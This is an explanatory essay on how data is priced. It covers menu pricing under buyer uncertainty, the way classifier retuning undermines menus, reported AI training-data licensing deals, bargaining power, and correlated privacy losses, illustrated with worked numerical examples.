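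## What do data sources not know about buyers, and what does that do to prices?

Sellers learn only part of what a buyer knows about its own model, data and plans, so they have to guess what their data is worth to each buyer. A seller loses the sale if it guesses too high and earns less than it could if it guesses too low. Sellers can limit these losses by offering several versions of the data at different prices and letting each buyer choose. Economists call this list of versions and prices a *menu*.

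### Buyers with different beliefs

Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin worked out in *The Design and Price of Information* (2018) when a seller earns more from a menu than from a single price. In their model, as Ravindranath, Jiang and Parkes (2026) describe it in *Data Market Design through Deep Learning*, a buyer must make a decision that depends on a fact it doesn't know. The seller knows the fact but not what the buyer believes about it. The seller offers a menu of reports, some of which reveal the fact only partly, and the buyer pays for a report before seeing it.

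Suppose lenders are deciding whether to approve a loan, and a right decision is worth $100 more than a wrong one. Half of the lenders are optimists who think the applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, so they would approve the loan without more information. The other half are pessimists who put the chance at 20% and would refuse it. A report that reveals whether the applicant will repay is worth $40 to an optimist, who has a 40% chance of being wrong without it, and $20 to a pessimist, who has a 20% chance. The seller earns an average of $20 per lender whether it charges $40 and sells only to the optimists or charges $20 and sells to everyone.

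The seller can earn more by also offering a partial report, which recommends approving a random half of the applicants who would repay and refusing everyone else.

| | Value to an optimist | Value to a pessimist | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | $40 | $20 | $40 |
| Partial report | $10 | $10 | $10 |

A pessimist gains when the partial report identifies a good applicant, which happens 10% of the time. An optimist who follows the report is right 70% of the time instead of 60%. Optimists therefore have no reason to prefer the partial report to the full one. The seller earns $40 from half of the lenders and $10 from the other half, or $25 on average.

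The partial report works because its mistakes are about applicants the optimist would have approved anyway. A report that revealed the truth half the time and nothing otherwise would also be worth $10 to a pessimist, but it would be worth $20 to an optimist. To keep optimists from buying this cheaper report, the seller would have to cut the price of the full report to $30, and would again earn an average of $20.

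*How to Sell Information Optimally* (2020) points out that buyers may disagree about which of two partial reports is better, whereas buyers of an ordinary product usually agree on which version is better. But *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?* (2022) restates the 2018 paper's result that the best menu always includes full information. When there are two possible facts and two possible decisions, the seller never needs to offer more than one partial report.

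Often the seller doesn't need to offer a partial report. If lenders' beliefs are spread evenly between certain default and certain repayment, the best price for the full report is $25. Half of the lenders buy it, and adding a partial report doesn't raise revenue. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) considers buyers who share the same belief but face different decisions. Depending on how the decisions differ, the seller should offer either full information alone or a menu of reports, each true with a stated probability and otherwise noise.

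### Buyers who know their model's mistakes

Unlike a credit report, which helps with one decision, training data improves a model that will make many. A developer buying training data knows what kinds of mistakes its current model makes but has not seen the cases the model will face. It can also choose how to combine the new data with its own. Huang and colleagues show that, because of this choice, the seller may gain nothing by offering a menu.

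Their example concerns AI providers that want to stop their chatbots from giving harmful answers. Each uses a classifier, a program that flags responses as harmful. Half of all responses are harmful. A type A provider's classifier wrongly flags 20% of safe responses and misses 40% of harmful ones, while a type B provider's wrongly flags 16% and misses 44%, so both are right 70% of the time. Type A makes up 2.5% of the market, type B 37.5%, and a third type, C, the remaining 60%.

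Prices are in units of accuracy, so a provider would pay 0.30 to raise its accuracy from 70% to 100%. If providers had to keep using their old classifiers in the way the seller recommended, the seller would do best with three datasets.

| Dataset | False alarms removed | Missed harmful responses corrected | Price | Intended buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for A | 20% | 40% | 0.10 | A |
| Designed for B | 55% | 100% | 0.26 | B |
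| Full information | 100% | 100% | 0.35 | C |

The seller would earn an average of 0.31 per provider. B's dataset would raise A's accuracy from 70% to 95.5%, but after paying 0.26, A would be slightly worse off than if it used its own dataset.

However, A can ignore its old classifier and start by allowing every response. Its accuracy without new data falls to 50%, but its only mistakes are the harmful responses it allows, and B's dataset corrects all of them. A gets perfect accuracy for 0.26. Huang and colleagues call this *retuning*.

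The other providers can do the same, so C has no reason to pay 0.35 for full information when it can get perfect accuracy from B's dataset for 0.26. The seller priced B's dataset lower only because it expected B to keep some of its old false alarms. If the seller left the menu unchanged, every provider would buy B's dataset and average revenue would fall to 0.26.

The seller's best response is to sell only the full dataset, at 0.30. All three types buy it, so the seller earns 0.30, less than the 0.31 it could earn if retuning were impossible. Every provider now has a perfect classifier, and C pays 0.05 less.

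#### When a single price is best

Huang and colleagues give a general condition under which the seller should offer only the full dataset. Let *α* be the share of all responses that a buyer's classifier wrongly flags and *β* the share that are harmful and get past it. If *f* describes how common each pair *x* = (*α*, *β*) is among buyers, a single price is best whenever

3*f*(*x*) + *x* · ∇*f*(*x*) ≥ 0

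for every possible pair, where ∇*f* is the rate at which *f* changes in each direction. The condition limits how quickly buyers become rarer as their models get worse. If *α* and *β* both double, for example, *f* may fall to an eighth of its previous value but no further.

An even spread of buyers easily meets the condition. Since a classifier is never worse than a coin toss, *α* + *β* lies between 0 and 0.5, and that sum is what full information is worth to the buyer. At a price *p*, a share 1 − 4*p*² of buyers will purchase, so the seller earns

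*p* × (1 − 4*p*²).

The seller earns the most, 0.19 on average, at a price of about 0.29, which two-thirds of buyers pay. If the seller knew every buyer's error rates, it could charge each one the full value of the data and earn 0.33. Just over half of the 0.14 difference goes to buyers with poor models, who would have paid more. The rest is lost because the data is worth less than 0.29 to buyers with better models, so they don't buy it.

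The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a single price to be best. A similar condition applies to models that sort items into more than two classes, if buyers' own datasets share a correctly labeled part and differ only in the errors in their remaining labels.

The model has one seller, whose best dataset removes every mistake and costs nothing extra to supply. Real datasets leave some mistakes uncorrected. The model also assumes that, for any given case, mistakes in the new data are independent of those in the buyer's own data, which would not hold if the same chatbot had labelled both. The argument against menus is more general, because a seller who offers a cheaper, incomplete dataset always has to consider how buyers could use it in ways the seller didn't intend.

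### What is known about real prices

Researchers have hardly tested these pricing theories on real sales. *DaDaDa* (2026) blames the lack of a benchmark of real-world prices.

Marketplace catalogues are the largest source of prices. Andrés Azcoitia and colleagues collected descriptions of hundreds of thousands of data products from nine marketplaces and 27 data providers for *What Is the Price of Data?* (2021). Fewer than 10,000 were paid products with a listed price. Their median price was a few thousand dollars, and some cost hundreds of thousands. According to *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024), data about telecommunications, manufacturing, cars and gaming was the most expensive.

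Andrés Azcoitia and colleagues think so few products had a price because sellers often prefer to negotiate and because marketplaces use free data to attract their first customers. Negotiating lets a seller learn something about the buyer before naming a price. *A Survey on Data Markets* mentions that sellers also offer private discounts to some buyers, such as large companies, who may therefore pay less than the published price.

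The same survey lists ten criteria that the marketplace Dawex suggests for estimating a price, including completeness, rareness, volume and the seller's reputation. The criteria mostly describe the data or the seller, which makes sense if sellers know little about the buyer. But they do little to help a seller tell apart buyers who value the same dataset differently.

#### Deals with AI developers

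Large purchases of training data rarely appear in catalogues. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) collects 73 publicly reported deals from 2016 to 2025. The amount was not public in 57 of them. The other 16 included News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI for about $250 million and a $44 million agreement between the academic publisher Wiley and an unnamed technology company.

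The disclosed amounts add up to $677.3 million, but this is not annual spending. The total includes all five years of the News Corp agreement but only one year of Google's $60 million annual payments to Reddit. It also uses the lowest figure wherever sources gave a range. Four entries on the list concern lawsuits, and six have an unclear status. Jia and colleagues warn that the list favours large, English-language and American deals, since they could include only what was public.

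Four entries come close to showing whether one seller charges different buyers different prices. Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI each licensed images from Shutterstock for a reported $25 million to $50 million. That range is too wide to show whether all four paid the same amount or one paid up to twice as much as another.

Secrecy probably helps frequent buyers more than it helps sellers. OpenAI, the buyer in 24 of the 73 entries, knows what it paid each time and can learn what sellers tend to accept. A publisher negotiating its first licence may know only the terms of its own negotiation, so it can learn little about what OpenAI would pay.

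The people who made the data usually receive none of the money, as far as the public terms show. Only six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with them, though others may do so under secret terms, so six is a minimum. The amount is known for only one of the six, a HarperCollins deal that pays $2,500 a book. Reddit said in early 2024 that it had made $203 million from licensing its data, but the volunteers who wrote the posts received nothing.

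Jia and colleagues attribute this partly to users' weak bargaining power. Platforms write terms of service that give them broad rights over what users post, then negotiate with AI developers without the users. This explains why little money reaches users, but it does not show that developers paid too little, since Reddit could have negotiated an excellent price and kept all of it.

### How bargaining power affects a price

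A seller can receive a low price even if it knows exactly what its data is worth to the buyer. Huang and Pinson (2025), in *How to Purchase Labels?*, study an analyst who wants to predict house prices and already knows each house's size and location but not what it sold for. The analyst buys the missing sale prices one at a time. If one of them would reduce the model's error by *l*, and each unit of error costs the analyst *φ* dollars, that sale price is worth *φl* to the analyst. If the seller will accept any payment of at least *η*, both sides gain from any price between

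*η* and *φl*.

Suppose the missing sale price is worth $50 to the analyst and the seller would accept $10. At $11 the analyst gets almost all of the $40 gain, and at $49 the seller does. Huang and Pinson compare the two extremes, in which the analyst pays either the seller's minimum or the full value of the improvement. In practice, the price depends on who can more easily refuse the deal. An analyst who can ask a thousand other sellers can insist on a price near $10, while a seller with several interested analysts may get close to $50.

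OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Perplexity account for more than 40% of the entries in Jia and colleagues' list, which suggests that developers may have bargaining power. But this concentration isn't enough to establish it, since the seller in the largest disclosed deal was also a large company and had a great deal of news to withhold. To judge which side did well, we would need to know the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay, and the public terms reveal neither.

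### Why one person's data may fetch little

The range itself can shrink when several people's data contains the same information. In *Too Much Data* (2022), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues study people who sell personal data to an online platform but value their privacy. Each person's data also reveals something about similar people, so once others have sold, a person has less privacy left to protect and will accept a lower price.

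Suppose two sisters can each sell health records to a company that wants to predict their future health. Before buying any records, the company predicts each sister's health with a mean squared error of 1. Each sister's records measure her health with noise of variance 1, so they alone would halve the company's error about her. Each sister values her privacy at $100 per unit of error, so she would want $50 to sell if the other did not.

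Now suppose both sell, and the correlation between their health is *ρ*. Under Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, the lowest price each will accept is

$100 × (2 − *ρ*²)² / (2 × (4 − *ρ*²)).

| Correlation | Price per sister if both sell | Total paid | Each sister's loss of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $100.00 | $50.00 |
| 0.5 | $40.83 | $81.67 | $53.33 |
| 0.9 | $22.20 | $44.39 | $62.70 |
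| 1 | $16.67 | $33.33 | $66.67 |

As the correlation rises, each sister loses more privacy and receives less money. At a correlation of 0.9, the company can buy both sisters' records for $44.39, less than the $50 it would pay for one sister's records alone. The price falls because each sister's records already reveal much of what the other would sell. A sister who sells is paid only for the additional privacy she loses by selling, not for what her records reveal about the other.

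The trade can take place even when it does more harm than good. Suppose the company gains only $50 for each unit its error falls, half of what the sisters lose. If their health were unrelated, it would gain $25 from each sister's records and would not pay $50 for them. With a correlation of 0.9, it gains $62.70 in total and pays $44.39, for a profit of $18.31. The sisters lose privacy worth $125.40, so together they are $81.01 worse off after the payment.

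If one sister refuses to sell but the other sells, the company still learns enough about the first to cost her $40.50 in lost privacy, and she receives no payment. A sister who sells for $22.20 therefore does not necessarily value her privacy at $22.20. Acemoglu and colleagues use this argument against the view that people who give away data for little or nothing must not care much about privacy.

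The low price depends on the sisters not coordinating. At $22.20, each sister does best to sell only if the other sells too. A sister selling alone would want $50, so both refusing is also a possible outcome. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when more than one outcome is possible, the company can steer people towards the one it prefers. Two sisters could easily agree to refuse, but millions of strangers on a platform would find it much harder.

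Competition between platforms does not necessarily raise the price or reduce the harm in their model. As one remedy, they propose that a trusted intermediary transform each person's data before the platform receives it, removing the part correlated with other people's data. The platform could then learn about the person who sold without learning about others. A tax tailored to each person could also produce the best outcome, but they consider this impractical.

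This argument applies to personal data. A photographer who sells pictures of traffic lights doesn't lose privacy when other photographers sell similar ones, so the lowest price the photographer will accept stays the same. But the most the buyer will pay falls, because another similar picture adds little to its model. Overlapping data can therefore lower a price by reducing either what the buyer will pay or what the source will accept.

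### Telling the causes of a low price apart

Suppose a publisher would license its archive for anything above $10,000, and a developer pays $20,000. Any of three causes could explain the price:

- **Ignorance.** The archive is worth $100,000 to the developer, but the publisher thinks it is worth about $20,000 and asks for that much.
- **Bargaining power.** The publisher knows the archive is worth $100,000, but it needs money soon and the developer can wait.
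- **Substitutes.** Another publisher has a similar archive. Either archive alone is worth $100,000 to the developer, but both together are worth only $120,000. If the developer already has the other one, this archive adds $20,000.

Publishing the terms of other deals would help most in the first case, though less if the buyers in those deals had very different models. In the second case, the publisher would still need money even if it knew more about the developer, but a second interested developer might help.

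In the third case, the developer would pay at most $20,000 for the second archive, however well informed or patient its owner is. If both publishers expect the developer to buy the other's archive, each can ask for at most $20,000, so they receive at most $40,000 for archives worth $120,000 together. If they negotiated jointly before either sold, they could ask for up to $120,000. Joint negotiation might also help publishers with weak bargaining power, so a higher price afterward would not show whether weak bargaining power or the low added value of a second archive had kept the price down.

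The developer can find out more reliably by running an ablation on the archive, as the large Chinese developers in the first section do with suppliers' data. It runs the test once with the competing archive in its training data and once without. If the publisher's archive helps only when the competing one is absent, the developer has a good substitute. If it helps a great deal in both tests, either ignorance or bargaining power must explain the low price. The publisher usually sees neither result, so it can't tell whether $20,000 was the most it could have got.
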